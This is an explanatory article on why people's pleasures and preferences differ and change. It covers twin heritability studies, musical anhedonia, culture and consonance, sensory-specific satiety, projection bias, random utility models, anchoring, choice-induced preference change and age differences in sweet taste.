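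The Australian data also help answer whether people who generally give low ratings really enjoy things less. The heritability of a person's average rating was between 26 and 41 percent, depending on the kind of picture. In a second sample of 1,231 twins, Bignardi and colleagues adjusted for each person's ratings of the same faces on a question unrelated to beauty. Heritability hardly fell, to 27 percent for scenes and 29 percent for faces, so a general habit of picking high or low numbers can't explain most of the genetic effect.

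### Living without musical pleasure

Some people get little or no pleasure from music, although they hear it normally and enjoy other things. Researchers call this specific musical anhedonia. To show that it exists, they have to rule out both poor perception of music and a general lack of pleasure.

*Dissociation between Musical and Monetary Reward Responses in Musical Anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero et al., 2014) compared three groups of ten people who got low, average or high pleasure from music. The groups were similar in their perception of music and their general sensitivity to reward. Everyone listened to pleasant music and played a game in which fast responses earned money, while the experimenters recorded their heart rate and the sweat on their skin. The low-pleasure group did not enjoy the music and their bodies did not react to it, but they responded normally to money.

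Winning money tests wanting at least as much as liking, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that people with musical anhedonia get normal pleasure from other things. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia* (2025) reports that they say they enjoy things like food and sex. They also still feel the urge to move to a rhythm, a response to music that most people find enjoyable.

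The leading explanation for why some people don't enjoy music is a weak connection between the brain areas that analyse sound and the reward system. *Understanding individual differences to specific rewards through music*, a 2025 review, proposes that a pleasure depends both on how well the reward system works overall and on how well it communicates with the brain areas that perceive the source of that pleasure. A fault in the reward system itself would reduce every pleasure, while a weak link from the auditory areas would reduce only the pleasure of sounds. Someone with this weak link could follow a melody perfectly well without enjoying it.

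Brain scans give this idea some support. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes BW, a person with severe musical anhedonia. The fibres connecting an auditory area on the left side of the brain to the left nucleus accumbens had a smaller volume in BW than in the comparison group. The nucleus accumbens contains one of the hedonic hotspots found in rats. Within the comparison group, differences in these connections also correlated with differences in how rewarding people found music.

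A single severe case can't show that the connection caused the anhedonia. BW might have fewer fibres there partly because of a lifetime of avoiding music. *Music reward sensitivity is associated with greater information transfer capacity within dorsal and motor white matter networks in musicians* links musical training to both greater pleasure in music and differences in brain structure. Areas outside the auditory and reward systems also seem to contribute.

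### One capacity for pleasure or many?

Among the Swedish twins, people who enjoyed music intensely were only slightly more likely to enjoy food, art and company intensely too. Enjoyment of music correlated at 0.29 with a general measure of how strongly people respond to good things, so the two shared about 8 percent of their variation (0.29² ≈ 0.08). The correlation would be stronger if people had a single capacity for pleasure.

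Bignardi and colleagues then asked how much of the genetic variation in enjoyment of music was shared with musical perception and general sensitivity to reward. They tested some of the twins on telling apart melodies, pitches and rhythms. Musical perception accounted for 12 percent of the genetic variation and general sensitivity to reward for 18 percent, while the other 70 percent was separate from both. Removing the overlap reduced the heritability of musical enjoyment, which is the genetic share of all its variation, from 0.54 to 0.38.

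These genetic effects can look more or less separate depending on what else researchers measure. In *Dimensions of music use motivations*, Hansen, Røysamb and colleagues (2025) asked 2,611 Norwegian twins why they listened to music, for example to manage their emotions or to feel close to others. They compared the answers with a much broader set of personality traits, including empathy and sensitivity to beauty. These traits accounted for 40 to 66 percent of the genetic variation in people's reasons for listening. Some of the 70 percent in the Swedish study could likewise reflect broad traits that it didn't measure, although wanting music for a particular purpose isn't the same as enjoying it.

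Even within music, different aspects of enjoyment appear to have partly different genetic influences. A model with separate but overlapping genetic influences on the five parts of the Swedish questionnaire fitted better than a model with one common genetic factor. The genetic correlations between the parts ranged from 0.45 to 0.77, where 1 would mean exactly the same genetic influences. In the Australian study, the genetic correlations between people's average ratings of different kinds of picture were similar, at 0.51 to 0.59.

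Together, the twin studies and musical anhedonia suggest that people have a general tendency to enjoy things, along with many narrower tendencies that can vary separately. Anna's love of music is a weak reason to expect that she also loves food, and hardly any reason to expect that she loves curry.

### Growing up in different cultures

Groups of people can differ in how coriander tastes to them for reasons that a known genetic variant does not explain. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, 13.0 percent of people of European ancestry said it tasted like soap, compared with 3.9 percent of people of South Asian ancestry (13 out of 335). The version of the gene associated with a lower chance of tasting soap was equally common in both groups, at about 37 percent of copies. South Asian cooking uses a lot of coriander, so familiarity may explain the difference, but other genes could also contribute.

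Music provides a more direct test of culture's influence. Western listeners usually find some chords pleasant (consonant) and others harsh (dissonant), and scholars have long debated whether this preference is inborn. *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (McDermott et al., 2016) found that the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon who had little contact with Western music, rated both kinds of chord as equally pleasant. Bolivians in a town and a city preferred the consonant chords, though less strongly than people in the United States did.

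The Tsimane' could discriminate between sounds about as well as Westerners, and they rated familiar sounds and rough, grating ones much as Westerners did, so they probably understood the task and could hear the difference. The experiment is less able to rule out an inborn leaning towards consonance that fades in people who seldom hear harmony, because it tested adults, who had had many years to get used to their own music. It is good evidence that people can grow up without a preference for consonance, but weaker evidence that everyone starts out indifferent.

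This influence of culture is compatible with the Swedish twin study, in which sharing a childhood home seemed to have no effect on enjoyment of music. A twin study can only explain differences among the people it includes, and nearly all these twins grew up hearing Western harmony. If that gave them all a liking for consonant chords, it would not have made them differ from one another.

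## Why does the same thing please a person at one hour and not at another?

After Anna finishes a large plate of curry at lunch, a second plate appeals to her much less than the first did, even though her genes and childhood are the same as before. Researchers have studied such short-term changes mostly with food, because they can make people full within an hour and ask them to rate the same food before and after.

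### Sugar, warmth and the state of the body

In 1971 the physiologist Michel Cabanac introduced the word alliesthesia (literally "changing sensation") for how the same stimulus can feel more or less pleasant depending on the state of the body. In his basic experiment, people rated how pleasant a sugar solution tasted, took 50 grams of glucose, and later rated the solution again.

*Sensory Specific Satiety in Man* (Rolls, Rolls and colleagues, 1981) summarises the findings of Cabanac's group. Glucose made sugar solutions less pleasant but did not change how pleasant salty ones were. A meal made food smells less pleasant but did not affect non-food smells. If people had simply felt duller after eating and rated everything lower, their ratings of the salty solutions and non-food smells should have fallen too.

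The change was slow, peaking about 45 minutes after the glucose, and it seemed to start in the gut. Swilling sugar round the mouth and spitting it out had no effect, but glucose delivered by tube straight into the stomach or duodenum produced the change.

In Thompson and Campbell's *Hunger in humans induced by 2-deoxy-D-glucose* (1977), people given a drug that leaves the body's cells short of glucose became hungrier and rated sugar solutions as more pleasant. Similarly, according to Cabanac's *Sensory pleasure* (1979), something warm feels pleasant when a person's body is too cold, and something cold feels pleasant when it is overheated. The salt-starved rats that reacted to brine as they would to sugar fit the same pattern.

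The pleasure seems to change while the sensation stays the same. Bedard (1989) notes that people in Cabanac's studies rated tastes as equally intense whether they were hungry or full, but less pleasant when full. This fits Berridge and Kringelbach's view that the brain adds pleasure to a sensation.

### Tiring of one food

Rolls and colleagues tested whether filling up on one food makes other foods less pleasant too. If pleasure in food depended only on how much nourishment the body needed, someone full of curry should lose interest in pudding as well. They had 32 students taste eight foods, including chicken, walnuts, biscuits and bread, and rate each from +2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant). Each student then ate as much as they wanted of one of the foods and rated all eight again.

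| Average change in pleasantness | After 2 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The food they ate | −0.97 | −0.83 |
| The seven other foods | −0.27 | −0.26 |

Rolls and colleagues call this sensory-specific satiety. If the fall of 0.27 for the other foods measures general fullness, then about 0.70 of the 0.97 was specific to the food eaten. Only four students ate each food, so the averages for single foods are shaky, but seven of the eight showed the effect. (The exception was roast beef.)

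A second experiment measured both liking and how much people ate. Twenty-four students, nearly all men, ate either sausages or cheese on crackers for lunch. Their liking for the food they had eaten fell by 1.06 points on average, while their liking for the other foods hardly changed (+0.01). They then got an unexpected second course. Those who got the other food ate about twice as much as those who got the same one again (2,937 against 1,394 kilojoules).

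The students also rated how much of each food they wanted to eat, from a very large amount (+2) to none at all (−2). For the food they had just eaten, this rating fell by 2.0 points, nearly double the fall in liking. The two scales have different labels, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But people seem to stop wanting more of a food before they dislike it. On average they rated the food close to neutral when they stopped eating.

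Two minutes is too short for the body to absorb much of a meal, so the cause is probably different from the one behind Cabanac's glucose results. Rolls and colleagues also mention a low-calorie orange drink and a low-calorie soup. Drinking either one made it less pleasant but had little effect on how pleasant the other was. *Sensory-specific satiety is affected more by volume than by energy content* reports that doubling the volume of a liquid food strengthened the effect, while doubling its energy made no further difference.

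Even a food's colour can affect how much its appeal falls after people eat it. *How Sensory Properties of Foods Affect Human Feeding Behavior* (Rolls, Rowe and Rolls, 1982) reports that when people were given chocolates that differed only in colour, the colour they had eaten lost more of its appeal than the others. Conscious memory seems to matter less. A 2016 article, *Sensory specific satiety*, cites a study in which amnesic patients showed the effect over several meals even though they couldn't remember what they had recently eaten. It also cites an experiment in which people ate 60 percent more from a four-course meal than from a single course.

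Cabanac (2020) argues that sensory-specific satiety is a "perfect synonym" for alliesthesia where food is concerned. He has a point about the definitions, since both terms describe an unchanged food becoming less pleasant as the eater's condition changes. But alliesthesia takes 45 minutes and needs sugar in the gut, while sensory-specific satiety takes two minutes and happens with almost no calories, so one name would cover at least two mechanisms. There may also be a slower form, as *Long-Term Sensory-Specific Satiety* (Rolls and de Waal, 1985) reports evidence from an Ethiopian refugee camp that people can tire of foods over much longer than a meal.

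### Putting the state into the utility function

Economists can describe changes like these with a utility function u(x, s), where x is the thing and s is the person's state when they have it. State dependence means that how much someone likes a thing depends on a condition such as hunger, temperature or what they have just eaten.

Suppose these are Anna's ratings of two dishes in two states. The numbers are invented, but her rating of curry falls by about as much as the ratings of the eaten foods did in the second experiment.

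| | Before lunch | Just after a plate of curry |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Fruit salad | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If Anna always picks the dish she will enjoy more, she chooses curry before lunch and fruit salad after it. Her choice reverses even though the numbers in the table stay the same. An observer who knew what she had last eaten could describe both choices with one function, while someone who knew only which dishes she picked might think her inconsistent. A table with three columns could produce Ben's circular choices among curry, stew and rice in the same way.

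*Savoring Satiety*, published in 2025, reported a reversal like Anna's in the laboratory. As participants kept drinking, they liked a glucose drink less and water more. In the second half of the task, they chose water every time.

Choices show only the order within a column. Concluding that Anna likes curry a whole point less after lunch also requires her ratings and the assumption that she uses the scale the same way when she is full.

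### Choosing for a later hour

People often choose for a state they are not in, as when they shop for the week or book a summer holiday in January. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias, and model it as a weighted average:

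predicted utility = (1 − a) × u(x, future state) + a × u(x, present state),

where a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 0 people predict their future liking correctly, and at a = 1 they expect to feel exactly as they do now.

Suppose Anna's canteen asks her at the end of lunch, when she is full of curry, what she wants at noon tomorrow. By then she will be hungry again, and will enjoy curry at 1.0 and fruit salad at 0.7. With a = 0.4, she predicts

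curry: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.0 = 0.6,

fruit salad: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.7.

She orders the fruit salad, and tomorrow she enjoys her lunch 0.3 less than she would have enjoyed the curry. If *a* were below 0.3, she would still underestimate how much she would enjoy the curry, but she would order it anyway and lose nothing. So a biased prediction does harm only when the error is large enough to change the choice.

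Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested something very close to this with 200 employees in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack to be delivered in a week, and asked them to choose it in advance from apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. Some people chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. Some expected their snack after lunch and others in the late afternoon. These are the shares who chose an unhealthy snack:

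| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Choosing after lunch | 56% | 26% |

People did take their future hunger into account, since expecting to be hungry raised the share by 30 to 36 percentage points. But being hungry when they chose also raised it, by 16 to 22 points, although that hunger would be gone in a week.

Loewenstein and colleagues take the choices of the two groups who were in the same state they expected to be in (78 and 26 percent) as people's true preferences. Applying their formula to the percentages gives an a of (42 − 26) / (78 − 26), or about 0.31, for hungry people choosing for after lunch, and (78 − 56) / (78 − 26), or about 0.42, for full people choosing for a hungry afternoon. These values are only rough illustrations, because the percentages count people and don't measure utility.

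People's choices a week later make the "true preferences" reading doubtful. When the experimenters came back with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. About 70 of the 99 people who had picked fruit took an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Roughly two-thirds of the fruit-choosers who chose at the same time of day as before, and so were presumably about as hungry, switched. In the group that chose after lunch both times, the share taking an unhealthy snack rose from 26 percent to about 70 percent.

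Projection bias can't explain a switch between two equally hungry moments. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this switch to people giving extra weight to whatever they will get immediately. In their illustration, a virtuous option is worth 25 now and 200 later, while a tempting one is worth 100 now and 100 later. Someone who counts everything later at half its value will put the virtuous option at 25 + 100 = 125 and the tempting one at 100 + 50 = 150, and choose the tempting one. If both options are in the future, all the values are halved, and the virtuous option wins by 112.5 to 100.

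### Coats, cars and the weather

Loewenstein and colleagues also apply their model to things people buy once and use for a long time. Suppose a coat costs the equivalent of 110 units of enjoyment but will give its buyer only 100, an average of 1 unit a day over 100 days of wear, so it isn't worth the price. On a day cold enough for the coat to give 2 units, a buyer with a = 0.3 expects a total of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130 and orders it. On a mild day the same person would undervalue the coat. But someone who has many chances to buy and finds returning things a nuisance will buy too much.

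*Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) tests whether cold weather leads people to order cold-weather items that they later don't want. It estimates that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F (about 17°C) lower. The effect is small, but returns are better evidence than sales, because a cold spell might increase sales by reminding people that they need a coat, and those people should be glad to keep it.

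The weather affects much larger purchases too. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* drew on more than forty million vehicle transactions and found that purchases of convertibles and four-wheel drives depended heavily on the weather when people bought them. The later version, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015), considers salience as well as projection bias. On a sunny day, a buyer may pay more attention to the folding roof without mispredicting how much they will enjoy it in November. Buchheim and Kolaska (2016), in *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor-Movie Tickets*, add that people may expect today's weather to last, which would be a mistake about the weather rather than their tastes. The snack experiment avoids that problem because people knew what time of day their snack would come.

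The formula also oversimplifies in two ways, both of which Loewenstein and colleagues point out. It uses the same a for every kind of state, so someone who has never been addicted to cocaine would predict an addict's cravings as accurately as their own thirst. It also can't describe someone who predicts hunger well when full but can't imagine being full when hungry. Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people don't notice their bias, though they allow that shoppers might know in general that they buy too much when hungry and still do it on each trip.

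### Which states belong on the list?

To use u(x, s), a researcher has to know which states matter and measure them. Even the snack study measured hunger only indirectly, by the time of day. Late afternoon differs from lunchtime in other ways, such as how tired people are, and someone who skipped lunch would have counted as full.

For some states, researchers don't yet know which way the effect goes. Early work by Cabanac's group suggested that long-term dieting prevented glucose from making sugar less pleasant. Frankham, Gosselin and Cabanac (2005), in *Diet induced weight loss accelerates onset of negative alliesthesia in obese women*, gave women a sweet sample every three minutes until they found it unpleasant. After three months on a weight-loss programme, the women reached that point sooner than they had at the start. Both results may be right, since they come from different people and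 different diets, but then the effect would depend on more than whether someone is dieting.

The table also grows quickly. Ten conditions with two levels each, such as hungry or full and warm or cold, can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each combination needs its own column. If the effects of the conditions simply add up, the researcher needs only 11 numbers per dish, one starting value and ten adjustments. But sensory-specific satiety makes the last food eaten part of the state, and with 100 dishes there are 10,000 pairs of a dish just eaten and a dish to come. The effect of one dish on the next can be hard to guess. In Rolls and colleagues' second experiment, eating sausages made chicken less appealing but tended to make biscuits and bananas more appealing.

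A researcher who can add states freely can explain any choice. If Ben chooses curry on Monday and stew on Tuesday, there is always some difference between the two days to put in s. If "the snack is within reach" counts as a state, u(x, s) perfectly fits the choices of the office workers who switched from fruit to chocolate, but it could not have predicted them. To make the function testable, the researcher has to fix the list of states before seeing the choices, and measure each state independently of what the person chose.

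## How consistent are people when nothing seems to have changed?

Even if a researcher records how hungry Anna is, what she last ate and how warm the room is, she might still rate the same curry 7 one week and 6 the next. This leftover inconsistency limits how accurately any utility function, however detailed, can predict her answers. Its cause is unclear. Anna may have a settled liking for curry that she reports imprecisely, or she may work out part of her answer when someone asks.

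### Ranking the same pictures twice

In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017) asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank eight pictures from least to most favourite, and again two weeks later. Participants did this for four sets of pictures: painted landscapes, photographs of the same places, painted portraits, and photographs of the same people. The stability score is 4 minus the average number of places a picture moved between the two rankings. Someone who gave the same order twice would score 4, someone who exactly reversed it would score 0, and someone who ordered the pictures at random would score about 1.37 on average.

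| Group | People | Stability score | Places the average picture moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of 3 to 6 | 13 | 1.94 | 2.06 |
| Children of 7 to 9 | 9 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| Adolescents | 11 | 2.68 | 1.32 |
| Students of 20 to 22 | 16 | 2.93 | 1.07 |
| Adults of 30 and over | 12 | 2.79 | 1.21 |
| Elderly people (average age 74) | 15 | 2.31 | 1.69 |

The students scored 2.93, about 59 percent of the way from chance (1.37) to perfect consistency (4). The elderly got 36 percent of the way and the youngest children 22 percent. This goes against the stereotype that young adults are fickle and old people are set in their ways.

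The groups are small, though, and the study compared different people rather than following the same people as they aged. The elderly participants lived in Austria and everyone else in the United States. Some of the youngest children may have found it hard to put eight pictures in order. Pugach and colleagues suggest that consistent taste depends on cognitive control, the ability to adapt one's thinking to the situation, which peaks in early adulthood. However, they didn't measure cognitive control. Poor memory is another possible explanation, since the youngest and oldest groups were also the worst at recognising the pictures. But earlier studies found that people with Alzheimer's disease ranked most kinds of picture about as consistently as healthy people of their age, so people don't seem to need to remember the pictures to rank them consistently.

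Pugach and colleagues also report an average rank correlation of only 0.27 between the two sessions, which is hard to reconcile with their own scores. Across all groups, pictures moved an average of 1.44 places in a ranking of eight, and changes of that size usually give a correlation of about 0.65.

A figure near 0.65 would be closer to what other researchers have found. In Leder and colleagues' study, the students' ratings of faces correlated at 0.80 with their own ratings a week later, compared with 0.71 for abstract art. Hönekopp found 0.74 for faces, also after a week. Pugach and colleagues cite a study in which nine adults' judgments of simple shapes, made about five months apart, correlated at around 0.6 to 0.7. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen had 40 people rank 15 art prints twice in one session. The two rankings correlated at 0.86 on average, but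 nobody gave exactly the same order both times.

Averaging cancels out independent errors in one person's answers, just as it does across raters. By the formula for alpha, the average of five ratings with a retest correlation of 0.71 would have a reliability of about 0.92. This is probably one reason scores on the music questionnaire, which combine many answers, correlated at 0.94 over a year.

### A stable value with random error

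Economists often treat inconsistency as error around a stable value. Random utility models add a random component to a person's underlying preferences (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021, *Does choice change preferences?*). Daniel McFadden developed the best-known version in the 1970s.

Suppose curry has a stable value v(curry) for Anna and stew has a stable value v(stew). Each time she chooses, a fresh error is added to each value, and she picks the dish with the higher total. If d = v(curry) − v(stew), she picks curry whenever

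error for stew < error for curry + d.

The probability of this depends on how the errors are distributed. McFadden's model uses the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance that an error is below e is F(e) = exp(−exp(−e)). If the error for curry is e, the chance that Anna picks curry is F(e + d). Averaging this over all possible values of e gives

P(curry) = ∫ F(e + d) × exp(−e) × exp(−exp(−e)) de,

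where the last two factors are the density of e. Substituting t = exp(−e) turns this into

P(curry) = ∫ exp(−t × (1 + exp(−d))) dt, from t = 0 to infinity,

which equals

P(curry) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

This is the logit formula. When d = 0 the probability is a half, and as d grows it approaches 1.

If d = 1, Anna picks curry with probability 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. On two separate days she makes the same choice with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 0.61. So her two choices differ 39 percent of the time, although her values never change. With d = 3 she picks curry 95 percent of the time, and her two choices differ only 9 percent of the time.

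If Anna picks curry on 73 percent of otherwise identical occasions, an observer can use the formula to work out that d = 1, which a single ranking can't show. This measures the gap relative to her errors, so if Ben's gap and errors were both twice as large as Anna's, he would pick curry with the same probability.

People contradict themselves most when two things are close in value, as the formula implies. Across the two groups in Chen and Risen's first experiment, 80 people chose between the prints they had earlier ranked 7th and 9th out of 15. Only 57 (71 percent) chose the one they had ranked higher.

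It is harder to show that such reversals are errors rather than real changes of mind. Chen and Risen argue that if people's preferences drift but their rankings are accurate, an old ranking should not help predict a choice once a newer ranking is known. They concluded that it did help among the 40 people who ranked the prints twice before choosing, but their numbers don't support this. Of the 31 people whose second ranking agreed with their first about which print was better, 28 (90 percent) chose in line with the second. Of the nine whose rankings disagreed, eight (89 percent) did so. The first ranking therefore added almost nothing to the prediction, although nine people are too few to be sure.

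### Values made on the spot

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein proposed that people often construct a value when they have to answer, rather than reporting one they already have, and that the form of the question affects the result. On this view, averaging Anna's answers to one form of question would still remove random error, but the average could differ from her average answer to another form. A random utility model with one fixed value per option can't produce such a difference if the errors are centred on that value.

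Slovic and Lichtenstein's main evidence was the preference reversal. Given a choice between a 90 percent chance of winning $10 and a 10 percent chance of winning $80, many people choose the safer bet. But when they have to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people ask more for the long shot. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when naming a price in dollars, and to the chance of winning when choosing. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that careless experiments had produced the pattern, but it persisted when they used real money.

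Random error may account for some of these reversals. Nobody should ask more than $10 for the safer bet, but someone who isn't sure what the long shot is worth could ask much more than that. Pricing errors can therefore be larger for the long shot, and most of them can be overestimates. But the errors would have to be very lopsided to make most people price the long shot above a bet they prefer.

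The case for constructed values is stronger if an irrelevant number can change them. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report six experiments on how people value familiar products and simple pleasant or unpleasant experiences. In some of them, people were first asked whether they would pay an amount taken from their social security number for something, and then asked the most they would pay. People with higher numbers tended to name higher prices, yet people still offered more for things that were noticeably better or larger. In an invented example, Anna might offer $10 for a plain wine and $15 for a good one, while Ben, after thinking about a higher number, offers $25 and $37. Both seem to have stable tastes, but the overall level of their prices is arbitrary.

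MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes a theory that preferences start out malleable and a person's first decision then fixes them for later ones. If so, consistency over time isn't good evidence that a value existed before the first question, because someone who answers arbitrarily once and then sticks to the answer will also be consistent.

How a question is asked can even affect whether people expect to pay for an experience or be paid for it. Ariely asked half of a group of students whether they would pay $10 to hear him read poetry, and the other half whether they would listen if he paid them $10. The first half then offered to pay between $1 and about $4, while the second half asked for between $1 and $5. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005) compares this kind of effect to the scene in Mark Twain's novel where Tom presents whitewashing a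 fence as a privilege, and his friends pay to take a turn and enjoy it.

A student who has never heard Ariely read can reasonably take the question as a hint about whether the reading will be enjoyable, because people don't usually charge for something unpleasant or pay others to do something enjoyable. That would be learning, and the student might answer more consistently after hearing one reading. A social security number contains no such information. Ariely and colleagues argue that rational learning can't explain their results and that experience with a product doesn't reduce the effect.

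The size of the effect is disputed. Alós-Ferrer and Granic cite two later studies, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) and Maniadis and colleagues (2014), that repeated anchoring experiments of this kind and got weaker results. They suspect that irrelevant details influence people most when the options are poorly described and no real money is at stake.

Even a strong anchoring effect on prices would not show that pleasure changes as easily as prices do. Anna could enjoy a wine just as much after thinking of a high number as after a low one, and be unsure only how many dollars that enjoyment is worth. Ariely and colleagues' participants still ranked better products above worse ones, so their order of preference was more stable than their prices.

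### Do people come to like what they choose?

Choosing something may also make people like it more. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment in which people rate a set of things, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. People usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. The traditional explanation is that people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, at having turned down something good or accepted something with faults, and they reduce it by changing how much they like the two things.

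In 2010 Chen and Risen showed that the experiment can produce this result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose Ben gives two paintings 7 out of 10, but his true liking is 7.5 for one and 6.5 for the other. His first ratings hid a difference of one point. Since he tends to choose what he really likes, the logit formula makes him choose the better painting with probability 0.73, if one rating point equals one unit of d. His second ratings will on average equal his true liking, so the expected second rating of the painting he chooses is

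0.73 × 7.5 + 0.27 × 6.5 = 7.23,

and that of the one he rejects is 6.77. The gap seems to have grown from 0 to 0.46. The choice didn't cause this. It only sorted the paintings into the one whose first rating was probably too low and the one whose first rating was probably too high.

Many older studies included a control group that rated everything twice without choosing, but this didn't solve the problem. The researchers typically dropped anyone in the main group who chose the item they had first rated lower, on average about a quarter of the group. They couldn't do the same in the control group because they didn't know what its members would have chosen.

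In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated the experiment 10,000 times with fixed preferences. The simulated ratings spread apart after hard choices but barely moved after easy ones, as dissonance theory also predicts. This happened without any change in preferences because an observer learns more from a hard choice about preferences that the first ratings missed. *When Flexibility Is Stable* cites a reply to Chen and Risen in which Sagarin and Skowronski showed that this artefact shrinks as people's choices become more random, because random choices are weaker evidence of what they like.

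To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen had one group rank 15 art prints, choose between the ones they had ranked 7th and 9th, and then rank all 15 again. The other group ranked the prints twice and chose only afterwards. In the first experiment, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the group that chose between rankings and by 1.75 places in the group that chose afterwards, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. In a second experiment with 100 people, who were promised the print they chose, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

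Another solution is to control what people believe they chose. In one experiment that Izuma and Murayama describe, a screen flashed meaningless letters, but people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to read. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked. When people knew a computer had made the choice, their ratings didn't change.

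In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), forty people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps. When they saw the pairs again, they chose the same face as before 93 percent of the time if there had been no swap, but only 57 percent of the time if there had. After swaps they hadn't noticed, the figure was 44 percent, so they chose the face they had originally turned down more often than not.

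This is a large effect, and the selection problem can't explain it, since the experimenter decided which trials to swap. But people had given reasons for liking the face they hadn't chosen and rated it while holding it, so some may have been trying to stay consistent with what they had said. Participants also rated the faces one at a time at the end of the experiment. The face they had originally chosen scored 1.2 points higher than the other on normal trials but only 0.2 higher on swapped ones, so the change wasn't limited to repeating a choice.

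The average effect of choosing across many studies is smaller. Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that dealt with the selection problem and got an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of traditional experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and estimated an effect of 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no sign that the estimate was inflated by failed studies going unpublished. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, 0.40 standard deviations would be a combined shift of about one place for the two prints in a ranking of 15.

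Choosing something may have no effect on later choices when there was little to reconsider. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested this with lotteries that paid real money. They first paired a lottery at random with one that was obviously better or obviously worse, which determined whether people rejected or accepted it. When they offered the same lottery against a new one with different advantages, people chose it almost equally often whether they had previously accepted or rejected it. The first choice involved no difficult trade-off, unlike the one in Brehm's experiment, so the result doesn't contradict Enisman and colleagues. It suggests that merely having picked something isn't enough to change what people choose later when the options are clearly described.

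Hard choices may change people's ratings because people think of new considerations while deciding. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) gives the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both are tasty. Having to choose makes the person think about health, so they take the orange and later rate it above the chocolate. The paper cites a reanalysis of earlier studies in which ratings made after a choice contained more information about that choice than ratings made before it. If the ratings moved apart only because of noise, both sets should be equally informative.

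Chen and Risen's control group can't separate this explanation from dissonance, because its members ranked the two prints for the second time before comparing them. Which explanation is right affects what the second rating measures, since someone who moves an orange up because it is healthy has changed their overall ranking of snacks but may enjoy eating the orange as much as before.

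## How do a person's pleasures change from childhood to old age?

Ben took ten years to start liking curry, so a two-week experiment would have missed the change. Most researchers study changes this slow by comparing people of different ages. This is much quicker than following the same people for years, but the results are harder to interpret.

### A taste for sweetness

Petty, Salame and colleagues (2020), in *Relationship between Sucrose Taste Detection Thresholds and Preferences*, combined American data on 108 children aged 7 to 9, 172 adolescents and 205 adults. Most of them tasted sugar water in pairs and pointed to the one they liked better. The winner then met a slightly weaker or stronger solution, until the person had picked the same one over both its neighbours. The children liked about 205 grams of sugar per litre best, the adolescents about 202 and the adults about 137. (A typical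 cola has about 110.)

Individuals varied widely around these averages. The rank correlation between age and preferred sweetness was −0.29, so age accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in people's ranks. Many adults must therefore like sweeter drinks than many children do.

The liking for sugar itself seems to differ with age, regardless of how well people taste it. Children needed a stronger solution than adults to tell sugar from water, about 3.5 grams per litre against 2.3, which might have explained why they like more sugar. But adolescents detected weaker solutions than children did and still liked the same sweetness, and sensitivity did not predict preference in any age group.

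The groups differed in other ways too. Of the 205 adults, 190 were women, and about three-quarters were overweight or obese. The adults were also born earlier than the children. In any study that tests everyone in the same year,

age = year of the study − year of birth,

so a 36-year-old has lived 28 years longer than an 8-year-old and was also born 28 years earlier. If today's children grew up on sweeter drinks than their parents did, they would like more sugar now and might still like more at 36. A comparison made in one year can't separate this effect of generation from an effect of ageing.

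*Sensory Preferences for Fat and Sugar in Adolescence and Adult Life* (Drewnowski, 1989) describes a study in which Desor and Beauchamp tested 44 people at ages 11 to 15 and again nine years later. Most preferred a weaker sugar solution the second time. Differences between generations can't explain this change, because both tests involved the same people.

Even when researchers follow the same people for years, they can mistake a change across society for an effect of ageing. If a whole country loses its taste for sugar over ten years, everyone in the study will seem to have lost it through ageing. *Changes in consumption of added sugars from age 13 to 30 years*, which pools studies that followed the same people, reports a small fall in sugar consumption over those ages and describes ageing as hard to separate from such trends. People can also eat less sugar without liking it any less.

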